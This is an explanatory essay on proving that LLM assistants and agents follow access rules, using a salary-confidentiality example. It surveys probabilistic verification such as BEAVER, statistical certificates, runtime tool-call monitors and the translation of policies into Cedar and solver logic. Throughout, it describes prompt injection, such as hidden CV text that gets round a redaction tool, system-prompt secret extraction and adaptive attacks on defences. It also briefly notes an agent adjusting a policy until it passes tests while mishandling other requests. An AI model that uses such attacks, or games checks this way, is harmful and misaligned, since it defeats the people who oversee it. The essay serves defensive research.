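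Their verifier, BEAVER, needs an output checker, a deterministic program that decides whether a finished answer satisfies a rule. BEAVER also keeps a frontier, the set of branches it has reached so far, some of them still unresolved. At each step it picks the likeliest unresolved branch. If that branch is a finished answer, the checker labels it as allowed or forbidden. If it is unfinished, BEAVER runs the network once to get the probability of every possible next token, and the longer branches replace the old one. At any moment,

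lower bound = total probability of the answers found to be forbidden

upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unresolved branches

The true chance of a violation must lie between the two, because an unresolved branch can at best lead only to allowed answers and at worst only to forbidden ones. (Wadhwa and colleagues bound the chance of compliance, which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose Ana's record is in the context, a contractor asks the staff assistant what she earns, and the checker forbids any answer containing "58,000". Each branch below adds a phrase instead of a token to keep the tree small.

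| Step | Likeliest unresolved branch | Probability | What happens | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty answer) | 1.00 | Splits into "I can't share that" (0.80), "Ana earns" (0.15) and "Let me check" (0.05) | 0–100% |
| 2 | "I can't share that" | 0.80 | Ends there (0.72) or ends after adding "Please ask HR" (0.08) | 0–100% |
| 3 | "I can't share that." | 0.72 | Allowed | 0–28% |
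| 4 | "Ana earns" | 0.15 | Ends with "a good salary" (0.09) or "58,000" (0.06) | 0–28% |
| 5 | "Ana earns a good salary." | 0.09 | Allowed | 0–19% |
| 6 | "I can't share that. Please ask HR." | 0.08 | Allowed | 0–11% |
| 7 | "Ana earns 58,000." | 0.06 | Forbidden | 6–11% |

Only steps 1, 2 and 4 run the network. After these three runs, the chance of a violation is provably between 6% and 11%. The gap between the two bounds is the 5% probability of "Let me check". The bounds depend on the accuracy of the checker, which allowed "Ana earns a good salary" even though that answer reveals something about her pay.

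The user sets a tolerance, 5% in this example, and BEAVER stops when no unfinished branch is more likely than that. It expands the most likely branch first, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the network. A branch can never be more likely than the one it grew from, so any verifier must expand every unfinished branch above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

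Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree for harmful answers only. They steer the search with a direction in the network's internal representations that tends to make harmful continuations more likely. The lower bound is sound even if the direction is a poor guide, because the combined probability of the harmful answers found can't exceed the true total. The method can therefore prove that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

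### Five models, three tasks

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used three tasks with 300 prompts each. In the first, the model had to supply a person's email address, and the checker looked for 3,294 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a failed energy company's emails. In the second, the model had to continue C or C++ code from just before a line known to be insecure. In the third, it had to continue a sentence chosen to provoke toxic language. Each request came with a system prompt that pressed the model to break the rule.

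A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that the chance of a violation is above 10%, safe if it proves that the chance is at most 10%, and open otherwise. The baseline is a verifier that draws whole answers at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same limit on network runs, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the baseline on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on insecure code. On email addresses, the two reached almost the same verdicts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many runs because it kept drawing the same few likely answers. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the two harder tasks.

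A "safe" prompt in this sense can still lead to a violation one time in ten, which no company would accept for salaries. A stricter threshold is possible, but BEAVER would then have to resolve nearly the whole tree. On the smallest model, lowering the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 took five to seven times as many runs, and the unresolved branches still held 15% of the probability on average for code and 18% for toxicity. For now, the method is much better at proving a prompt dangerous than at proving it safe.

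A cautious assistant may be harder to certify, because there are many ways to phrase a polite refusal and each has a small probability. Wadhwa and colleagues found this with a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the toxicity task, that reasoning ended in a decision to refuse in 301 of 500 cases, but BEAVER could certify only one of those 301 answers as safe.

The proofs also cover only short answers, up to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, and longer answers take more computation. Each proof holds for only one prompt. Producing one requires the model's next-token probabilities, so a company that rents its model through an online service usually can't do it. BEAVER also can't directly test the salary equation, because its checker evaluates a single answer and the equation compares answers under two salaries. Someone could perhaps build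 a tree for each salary and compare the probabilities of matching answers, but the paper doesn't attempt this.

A company with a reliable output checker can more simply run it on every answer and block the forbidden ones. This gives a firmer guarantee than a 10% bound, although blocking can itself reveal a secret, as with the contractor who tries one number after another. BEAVER is most clearly useful where nobody can enforce such a filter. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filter, so the model's developer has good reason to measure how it behaves without one before release.

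### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

A user can send many different prompts, so researchers also try to certify many at once. They define a probability distribution over prompts, draw some at random, count the violations and infer a range for the overall violation rate. For this range they usually use the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934. At a confidence level of 95%, the method produces an interval that contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. It treats the model as a black box, so it works for models of any size.

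*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for writing such distributions. The programmer builds a graph whose nodes hold pieces of a scenario, and the program turns randomly chosen parts of the graph into prompts. In one example, the graph links harmful questions with related meanings, and a random path through it becomes a conversation that moves from one question to the next. For the staff assistant, the nodes might hold pretexts, languages and ways of referring to a salary. The language ensures that the program draws each prompt independently and from the same distribution, as the statistics require.

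Chaudhary and colleagues combined this with BEAVER and concluded, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts. They argue that failures on some inputs are inevitable in such large input spaces, so statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees possible for real deployments. This may be true of guarantees about a large model's own behaviour, but a system that keeps Ana's record out of the contractor's session provides a stronger guarantee.

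Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task from distributions of this kind. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, 145 of the 300 email prompts were risky, so with 95% confidence, at least 42% of all prompts in that distribution are risky. The other four models had slightly higher bounds. The paper's introduction gives the 42% bound for all three tasks, but its detailed results support it only for email addresses. The lowest bounds for the other two tasks are 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity.

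These percentages depend heavily on how the experimenters built the distribution. The email distribution contains 10,000 prompts, made from 50 requests, one persona and 20 sentences that add pressure, such as an instruction not to redact the address. A different persona might produce quite different percentages. Each request also lists five other people with addresses at the same email provider or company, so a model might sometimes guess an address from the pattern without having memorised it.

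The certificate also gives only a lower bound on risk. It counts open prompts as not risky, so the true share of risky prompts may be higher than the top of the interval. A developer would need a different calculation to prove that the share is below a given level.

### A thousand clean trials

Suppose the company's testers draw 1,000 messages independently from some distribution, and the assistant never discloses a salary. If the true rate of disclosure is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when

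p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the violation rate were higher than 0.3%, fewer than one test in twenty would find no violations. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.3%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of the formula, which gives about 0.37%.

Now suppose a contractor sends 1,000 further messages from the same distribution. If the rate is 0.3%, the probability of at least one disclosure is

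1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

The two 95% figures match because the bound is the rate at which 1,000 trials have a 5% chance of all being clean, and so a 95% chance of at least one violation. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. Testers who make only as many attempts as the attacker can rule out very little. To keep the attacker's chance of success over 1,000 messages below 1%, the rate would have to be about 0.001%, and confirming this would take around 300,000 clean trials.

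Published results have the same limitation. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) proposes a defence against forged notes in an agent's memory, and reports that an automated attacker never succeeded in 300 attempts. But the 95% interval for the attacker's success rate extends to 1.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 53 attempts.

An output checker placed after the model can lower the bound. Alpay and Alpay prove that if the model proposes a forbidden action with probability at most δ, and the checker misses at most a share r of such proposals, the action goes through with probability at most δ × r. If δ is 0.3% and r is 5%, the result is 0.015%. But the miss rate must hold for the violations that actually reach the checker, and an attacker who asks for the salary in French words may produce mostly violations it misses. Alpay and Alpay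 point out that if the rule is only in the prompt, the secret is in the model's context and protection depends entirely on δ.

### Leak rates in 2026

Most leak rates measured in 2026 are far too high for this arithmetic to be reassuring. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested nine model configurations that were given protected data and access rules enforced only by the prompt. They disclosed protected values in 56 of 219 adversarial tasks (26%) and in 5 of 220 ordinary tasks (2%), where nobody had asked for those values. The paper treats the rate on ordinary tasks as more alarming for a deployed system, and those leaks are at least harder to attribute to attackers.

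The nine configurations differed widely. Three leaked nothing in the adversarial tasks, but each of these faced only about 24 tasks. Even if the tasks were independent draws from one distribution, observing no leaks in 24 trials would give a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the leak rate. The paper doesn't count these three as successes, because the protected data was in the model's context every time.

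*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) tested whether an automated attacker could extract a secret string that each model's system prompt told it to protect. About eight in ten models leaked, meaning that they reproduced the exact string in at least one dialogue. One such dialogue proves that a model can leak but doesn't show how often it does, so a model could leak in this test and still have a low rate in the other benchmark. The string also had no meaning, so the result may not carry over to salaries, which a model might guard more or less carefully.

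### Attackers choose their inputs

A bound over a distribution limits the average chance of a violation, but an attacker can choose messages for which the chance is higher. One assistant might disclose a salary in 0.3% of runs whatever the message, while another always discloses it for three messages in every thousand and never for the rest. Both have a rate of 0.3% over the distribution, so they would pass the same tests equally often. But once someone finds one of the second assistant's weak messages, every contractor can reuse it and succeed every time. An attacker can also write a message outside the distribution, which the certificate doesn't cover.

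This is the main objection to statistical certificates, and there is strong evidence for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its developer's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

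The original tests measured success rates for fixed collections of known attacks, or for general-purpose attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. A Clopper–Pearson interval around such a rate could have been correct and still not have predicted the later results. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences against strong attackers, including people, who adapt to each defence. They note that cryptographers typically define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power. No distribution certificate meets that definition, unlike the guarantee for the encryption key.

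*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method that searches for a good prompt for a guard classifier and certifies a bound on how often the guard misses attacks. The paper acknowledges that a change in the mix of attacks or in the users can invalidate the certificate, and that the bound doesn't cover adversaries who adapt. The probabilistic certificates that Kezins and colleagues calculated for guard classifiers depend on a similar assumption that conditions stay the same.

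An attacker might also behave well until the test is over, so that the company bases its certificate on a clean record. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses an attacker who tries to cause as many violations as possible after certification. Keeping the moment of certification secret may not help much, because the attacker may be able to infer it. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker sees receipts that read "review" with probability 0.8 during the assessment and 0.2 afterwards. A receipt without that word is therefore four times as likely after the assessment as during it. If the receipts are independent, five of them in a row are 4^5, or 1,024, times as likely.

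The objection is weaker when nobody is attacking. Ordinary employees don't search for weak points, and their questions this month probably resemble last month's, so a certificate based on past questions could reasonably bound the rate of accidental disclosures. The objection also doesn't apply to BEAVER's bounds for a single prompt, which hold no matter who chose the prompt. But there would have to be a bound for every prompt a contractor might choose, which again raises the problem of too many inputs.

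### Bounding an agent's actions

Another use of probability leaves the model's behaviour out of the calculation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) studies a runtime monitor, trusted code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. The monitor applies a policy written in Datalog, a simple logic language whose rules have the form "this is true if those are true". Even if an injection takes complete control of the model, every tool call must pass the monitor.

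The monitor uses probabilities because it often can't be certain of the facts. A classifier may give a document a 45% chance of being confidential, and a redaction tool sometimes fails. Earlier monitors converted each probability to a yes or no. Suppose an outgoing message draws on two texts that are confidential with probabilities of 45% and 25%. With a cut-off of 50%, such a monitor treats both as not confidential and allows the message. But the chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't.

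Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the individual numbers, however the events are related. In their main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If all three events are independent, the merged file is sensitive with probability

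0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, which contributes 0.1, and file B is sensitive only on other occasions, which contributes 0.2, for a total of 0.3. A monitor that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more stops this one in the second calculation but not in the first.

The gap is larger when an agent repeats a step. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time and the agent runs it twice, assuming the runs are independent gives a failure rate of 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

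The exact calculation considers every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each fact. To save time, Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. More scenarios satisfy these looser conditions, so the calculated maximum can rise but never fall, and the bound remains sound. They tested this approximation on records of agents' tool calls from two benchmarks, where it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. It blocked every run that the exact calculation would have blocked, and at most 2% of the runs it blocked were ones that the exact calculation would have allowed. However, they left out the more complex runs and generated the classifier's probabilities at random, so the test assesses the calculation, not how often real agents leak data.

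On long runs, the bound can become useless. If an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being sensitive, then in the worst case exactly one of them is always sensitive. The bound is then 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. A company that knows how the files are related can use this information to get a tighter bound.

The guarantee also assumes that the monitor can't be bypassed, that its rules correctly describe what each tool does to data, and that the failure rates are right. A company can estimate a failure rate by running the tool on labelled examples and taking the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval. That rate holds for inputs like the examples, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues have to assume that attackers can't influence how often the tools fail. They suggest that this is reasonable if the tools receive only trusted inputs or resist manipulation, but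 they leave when that is true outside the paper's scope. If hidden text in a CV persuades the agent to spell out the salaries in words before it redacts the file, a tool that looks for digits may fail every time. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 100%, the bound in the example rises from 30% to 100%, but a monitor using the old rate would still calculate 30%.

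## The view that instructions should be translated into logic

Nobody can prove anything about the sentence "contractors may see none" until someone decides exactly what it means. Some researchers and companies therefore work on the rule instead of the model, translating the rule into a formal language in which every term has one meaning, so a program can reason about all possible requests at once. This is feasible because a policy is tiny compared with a neural network. The salary rule depends on four yes-or-no facts about each request, whereas Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters.

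Cloud companies already do this for ordinary permissions. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), AWS uses automated reasoning to work out who can access a customer's resources and whether a storage bucket is open to the internet. The newer idea is to have language models translate English documents into formal rules, and to apply those rules to AI agents.

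### The salary rule in predicates

A predicate is a statement with blanks, which becomes true or false once someone fills them in. Let x be the person asking and y the person whose salary they ask for. The salary rule needs the predicates hr(x), employee(x) and contractor(x), which give x's roles, and x = y, which is true if people ask for their own salary. The rule permits some requests and forbids others, so the translation has two halves:

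permit(x, y) = hr(x) or (employee(x) and x = y)

forbid(x, y) = contractor(x) or (employee(x) and x ≠ y)

The condition "employee(x) and x ≠ y" translates the word "only" in "employees may see only their own".

To find contradictions, one might ask an SMT solver whether all the rules can be true together. They can, but this is no comfort, because a company with no HR managers and no contractors would satisfy them without difficulty. The useful query is whether a single request can fall under both halves:

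Is there an x and a y such that permit(x, y) and forbid(x, y)?

The solver either returns an example or proves that none exists. Here it returns one. Suppose Dan works part-time as an employee of the company and also does a separate job for it as a contractor. He asks the assistant for his employee salary. The rule permits this because he is an employee asking for his own salary, and forbids it because he is a contractor.

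| Who asks | Whose salary | permit | forbid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Own | true | false | Allowed |
| Employee | Ana's | false | true | Forbidden |
| Contractor | Ana's | false | true | Forbidden |
| Employee and contractor (Dan) | Own | true | true | Conflict |
| Employee and HR manager | Ana's | true | true | Conflict |
| Outside auditor with none of the three roles | Ana's | false | false | Undecided |

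Four yes-or-no facts give 16 combinations. The rule allows four, forbids four, contradicts itself in six and leaves two undecided. A person could check 16 cases by hand, but a rule with amounts or dates has too many. For a rule that lets managers see appraisals from the past year, the solver handles the condition "age ≤ 1 year" directly instead of trying every possible age.

A query for requests that satisfy neither half finds the undecided ones, such as the auditor's. Google has a similar tool for the Common Expression Language, which many cloud systems use for their access rules. Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* describes one of the tool's examples, in which an engineer assumes that every request uses a port above 1024 or no higher than 80. A port is a number that identifies which service a message is for. The assumption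 fails for port 443, which secure websites use.

### Comparing an old policy with a new one

The solver can find the conflict, but the company has to resolve it. Suppose it decides that the word "only" doesn't apply to HR managers, that contractors see nothing whatever other roles they have, and that the assistant refuses everyone else:

allow₁(x, y) = (hr(x) or (employee(x) and x = y)) and not contractor(x)

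Every request now has exactly one answer. Dan's answer is no, and he complains. Someone in HR then limits the ban to contractors who aren't also employees:

allow₂(x, y) = (hr(x) or (employee(x) and x = y)) and not (contractor(x) and not employee(x))

Before adopting the change, the company can use the solver to check whether the new policy permits anything the old one forbade, by searching for a request that satisfies allow₂ but not allow₁. The solver returns Dan's request, which the change was meant to allow. If the company excludes requests for one's own salary and runs the solver again, it returns a request from Eva, an HR manager on the staff who also has a small contract with the company. The old policy denied all her requests, and the new one lets her see every salary.

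Perhaps Eva should have that access, but nobody had decided to give it to her. A narrower change adds only what Dan asked for:

allow₃(x, y) = allow₁(x, y) or (employee(x) and x = y)

This time the solver proves that the only new permissions let employees see their own salaries. The proof covers every combination of roles, including those HR has never encountered.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a stricter query that tests whether two rules permit exactly the same requests. Its example is a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in a production system. An AI agent shortens the rule and drops the brackets, so "in production" no longer applies to both ports. Sean Huh, who announced the tool, warns that an agent can adjust a policy until it passes all the existing tests and still get other requests badly wrong. A solver avoids this weakness because it isn't limited to requests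 that someone thought to test.

### Automated Reasoning checks

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a paid service that compares a chatbot's answers with a formal policy. A customer uploads a document of its rules. As AWS explained when it introduced the service, the system splits the document into small units, translates each into logic, checks the translations and combines them into one model, which the customer can then edit. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into values for the policy's variables, and a solver checks those values against the rules.

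Suppose a contractor asks whether he may see his own salary, and the staff assistant says yes. The translation might be "contractor = true, own salary = true, allowed = true". This contradicts the rule, so the service returns INVALID and cites the rule. The solver proves the contradiction, but models translate both the document and each answer, and the proof doesn't cover those translations.

AWS acknowledges that a VALID result covers only the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. It gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service might judge the statement valid.

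This limit is more serious for an access rule. "Ana earns 58,000" makes no claim about who may see what, so the service has nothing to check against a policy with variables only for roles and permissions. The company could add a variable for whether an answer reveals someone else's salary, but a model would then have to set it correctly for every hint and paraphrase. The service is better suited to checking whether the assistant describes the salary rule correctly than whether it follows the rule. That is useful for questions about leave or benefits, and AWS lists human resources among the service's intended uses.

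The service also only returns findings about answers, which AWS calls "detect mode". The application then decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user to clarify. AWS states that the service does not protect against prompt injection.

### Cedar and its proofs in Lean

Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, is for deciding whether to allow an action. A Cedar policy consists of permit rules and forbid rules. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and it refuses everything else. The ban on contractors could look like this, where the principal is whoever makes the request and the resource is the salary record:

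forbid (principal in Role::"Contractor", action == Action::"viewSalary", resource);

Because of this convention, every request gets a single answer, but a bad translation can go unnoticed. Suppose a model translates "employees may see only their own" literally, as a rule forbidding employees to view anyone else's salary. HR managers are also employees, and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so they could no longer see other people's salaries. The right translation in Cedar is a rule permitting employees to view their own salary, since Cedar already refuses any request that no rule permits. The conflict query would reveal the mistake, because an HR manager's request to see someone else's salary would match both a permit rule and a forbid rule.

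Cedar's developers wrote a mathematical model of how Cedar reaches decisions in Lean, a system in which people write proofs and a small program checks every step. They proved that, for every policy, Cedar denies any request that matches a forbid rule or matches no permit rule, and that the order of the rules never changes the decision. Companies run a separate version written in the programming language Rust, which the developers compare with the Lean model on large numbers of random inputs. Craig Disselkoen and co-authors reported in 2024 that work on the proofs had uncovered four bugs and random testing another 21.

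These theorems show that Cedar's design applies a policy as written, and they would also hold for a policy that let contractors see the whole payroll. Checking a particular company's policy takes queries like the ones about Dan and Eva. Cedar can translate policies into constraints for an SMT solver, and the developers have proved in Lean that this translation preserves their meaning. If the solver finds that no contractor can see a salary, that is true of the Cedar policy, but there is no such proof for the translation from English to Cedar.

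### From English to Cedar in AgentCore

AWS implements this step in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The platform's Policy feature checks each tool call that passes through its gateway against Cedar rules, and blocks calls the rules don't permit. A developer can write a rule in English and have a model draft the Cedar version. The service then checks that the draft refers to tools that exist, and uses automated reasoning to flag drafts that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy.

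A draft can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. Suppose the developer writes "Contractors may not see salaries", and the model drafts a rule that blocks the tool for viewing a salary record. Another rule lets everyone run departmental reports, one of which lists salaries. The draft is well formed and neither blocks nor allows everything, but contractors can still read salaries in the report. Someone who knows what the reports contain would have to catch the error.

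Greenlight, a service that AWS released as a preview in December 2026, gives the reviewer more help. Help Net Security reports that a model drafts policies from procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning flags conflicting rules and finds routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. This lets the team judge the translation partly by its effects, which is probably easier than judging it from the code.

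Sondera, a start-up, also has models translate English into Cedar, then checks the translation with a theorem prover and simulated attacks. In a press release, Sondera (2026) describes a test on a medical benchmark whose policy has 88 rules. The company reports that it translated more than the 23 rules earlier researchers had coded by hand, and that the translated rules blocked all 99 attempts to make an unsafe change to the records. The result is promising, but it comes from the vendor. Many of the 88 rules may still have no formal version, and a prover can't check a rule that nobody has translated. Even if the 99 attempts were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 3%.

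### NVIDIA's policy prover

An agent that works for hours may need permissions that nobody foresaw, so someone has to review its requests for more. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes how NVIDIA applies solvers to this problem in OpenShell, its software for running agents in isolated environments. The basic query is about containment, that is, whether everything in a proposed policy lies inside a boundary that the operator has set:

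Is there an action that the proposed policy permits and the boundary forbids?

This has the same form as the query that found Eva. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* explains that the prover either proves that the permissions stay within the boundary or finds a specific action that exceeds it. The comparison includes access the agent gets indirectly through the services it uses. Human or AI reviewers use the result when deciding on the change, and a separate program, the supervisor, blocks requests that break the policy in force.

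NVIDIA's prover avoids part of the translation problem because it compares two formal objects. The operator could still set the wrong boundary, or the model of the permissions could omit something. NVIDIA claims only that the prover covers "modeled permissions".

NVIDIA tested OpenShell in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions, using agents that tried to gain write access to a protected software repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which included permission to write. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect. This is a good reason to place a deterministic check behind an AI reviewer. It is weaker evidence for the prover, because there was only one such case and the proposal was malformed, so a simple format check might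 have caught it.

### How often the translation is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that the formal rule may not mean what the English meant. Li and Song (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*: "Automated verifiers do not prove vague intentions; they prove explicit claims." Only one of eight readings of a sentence allowed Ben's request to see Ana's old salary, which shows how easily the meaning can change. A solver would find nothing wrong with any of the eight.

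*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies of AI agents, concludes that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The lower figure appears to be the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the Planetarium benchmark by Max Zuo and co-authors. Planetarium gives a model a description of a task, such as how some blocks are stacked and how they should end up, and tests whether the model's PDDL describes the same task as a correct version.

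About 96% of GPT-4o's translations had valid syntax, and 94% described a problem that had a solution. Most of the wrong translations would therefore have passed a check for syntax or for contradictions. Current models would probably do much better, and planning problems differ from access rules, so the 24.8% is a poor estimate for the staff assistant. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. But wrong translations are likely to keep passing such checks, because no check of the formal text alone can detect that it describes the wrong thing.

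Li and Song cite a similar pattern in formal specifications for programs. On single-function tasks, models wrote valid syntax more than 99% of the time and passed verification more than 58% of the time. On tasks with several interacting functions, their syntax was still valid in about 96% of cases, but they passed verification in only 3.69%.

AWS gives a far higher figure for its own service. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and describes the guarantees as mathematically rigorous. A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, adds that the figure applies to unambiguous translations from English into logic. If the service flagged one answer in five as ambiguous, the 99% would apply only to the other four.

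In a 2025 paper on the method, Sam Bayless and colleagues at AWS report measured "soundness" above 99%, meaning that the system very rarely approves a statement that doesn't follow from the policy. A sound verifier in the usual sense never does so. The solver may well be sound in that sense, with the remaining errors coming from the translation. An error rate below 1% is good for a service that catches mistakes in answers about company policy, but less reassuring against an attacker who can rephrase a request until the translation fails.

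### Redundant translations and generated tests

AWS's main safeguard is to have several models translate the same text and to report an ambiguity if their translations differ too much. This helps less if the models make the same mistakes, which they may well do because models often learn from similar text.

Even perfect agreement shows only that the models interpreted the text the same way. Three models might all interpret "confidential" one way when the company meant the other. Comparing models is better for detecting that a sentence is ambiguous than for finding the meaning its author intended.

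Another safeguard is to generate test cases from the translated policy and ask a person whether the results are right. For the salary rule, a generated case might be "Dan is an employee and a contractor and may not see his own salary." Someone in HR can judge this without knowing any logic. AWS uses such scenarios to test the rules, and it uses questions with sample answers to test the translation of conversations. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes a feature that also generates the questions and answers.

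However, tests generated from a policy can't easily reveal what the translation left out. If the model drops the sentence about contractors, no scenario will include them. AWS addresses this with a fidelity report, which links each formal rule to the sentences it came from and scores how much of the document the policy covers. The report should reveal a missing sentence, but not necessarily an unwritten exception that everyone at the company knows.

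IronCurtain, an early research project by the security engineer Niels Provos, automates more of the review. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes how users write a "constitution" for their agent in plain English. One model compiles it into rules, other components generate test scenarios and compare the rules with the original intent, and a judge revises the policy until it matches that intent as closely as possible. A trusted program then allows each tool call, blocks it or refers it to the user. Comparing the rules with the intent can't prove that they match, because the English text has no formal meaning to check the rules against.

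### A query that the user can read

AWS's refinement tool diagnoses failed tests and proposes changes to the logic, but a customer must approve each change. Approval helps only if the customer understands the change. AWS also has a newer policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can depend on what an agent has already done. For example, a rule can cap an agent's payments at $100 a day. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that Dogwood policies can look hard to read and write, but says AI coding agents already write them well. People who rely on a model to write a rule because they find the language difficult may also struggle to check it.

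Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, address this problem with Astrogator, a system that verifies programs in Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Astrogator expresses the user's request in a formal query language that resembles English and uses the same concepts as the user. The user confirms that the query matches what they meant, without having to check the program, and a verifier then checks whether a model's program does what the query requires.

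For the staff assistant, such a query might read "Allow employees to view salary where owner is requester, except contractors". Each phrase would have a fixed definition, and Dan's manager could probably see from the query that Dan will get no answer. The verifier would check that many lines of code have exactly this effect, which people are bad at doing.

Councilman and colleagues give examples of errors that users would be unlikely to notice. One program should replace the line that sets the variable "key", but it searches for any line that begins with those letters, so it may also overwrite the variable "keys". An access rule could fail in the same way if it gave salary access to every group whose name begins with "HR", including "HR-contractors". Other programs use a package name that is correct on one version of Linux and wrong on another.

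Councilman and colleagues tested Astrogator on 21 programming tasks. It verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Failing to verify a correct program wastes time but does no harm. Any of the other 8% of incorrect programs that the verifier accepted would matter more for security. The test also covers a narrow language, which they chose partly because its programs are easier to verify, and they don't expect their particular solution to work for every language.

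They also acknowledge that confirmation doesn't catch requirements the user never stated. If a user asks for "a file at /some/path", the request doesn't specify who owns the file or who may read it. The user may have firm expectations about both, but the query will contain neither, so a program that lets everyone read the file would satisfy it. A query in near-English might make such omissions harder to notice, because readers fill them in without thinking, as they do with the exception for HR managers.

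One could avoid translation by keeping the specification in English and having a model do the checking. Li and Song do this for memory errors in C and C++ programs. Their system, NLForge, writes a short description of what each function requires and guarantees, and uses that description to check the function's callers. On several groups of test programs, this worked better than giving a model all the code at once. But because the checking relies on a model's judgement, the result is not guaranteed to be sound.

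### Consistent rules and obedient models

Translation establishes the most modest of the four claims about a prompt, that its instructions are consistent. The proof covers only the formal version, so someone has to accept that this version matches the English. Translation is still useful, because the company learned that its rule contradicted itself in six of 16 cases before anyone had run a language model.

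The proof doesn't show that the model obeys the rule on even one input, because none of the formulas contains a term for the model's answer. If the company replaced its model with one that sent the payroll to anyone who asked, every result about allow₁ would still be true. Putting the corrected rule back into the system prompt may help, since a model can hardly follow a contradictory rule, but the model may still not follow the corrected one.

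*FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) provides some evidence on that question. It presents a method for writing prompts as finite state machines, which are sets of states with rules for moving between them. The paper tests the method on a kindergarten maths tutor that has three states: choosing a difficulty, easy questions and hard questions. In either question state, the model should ask one question, wait for the answer, judge it, and offer the child more questions or a change of difficulty. The designer also specifies who takes part, what each participant does, where the conversation starts and ends, what triggers each move between states, and what must never happen.

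An engineer could prove properties of such a machine. For the staff assistant, it might have states for identifying the user, answering and refusing, and a solver could confirm that no path leads from "contractor" to "answer". But the machine exists only as text in the prompt, and nothing forces the model to follow it. Jin therefore measures conformance by comparing the model's behavior in test conversations with what the machine prescribes, with a score of 1 meaning perfect conformance.

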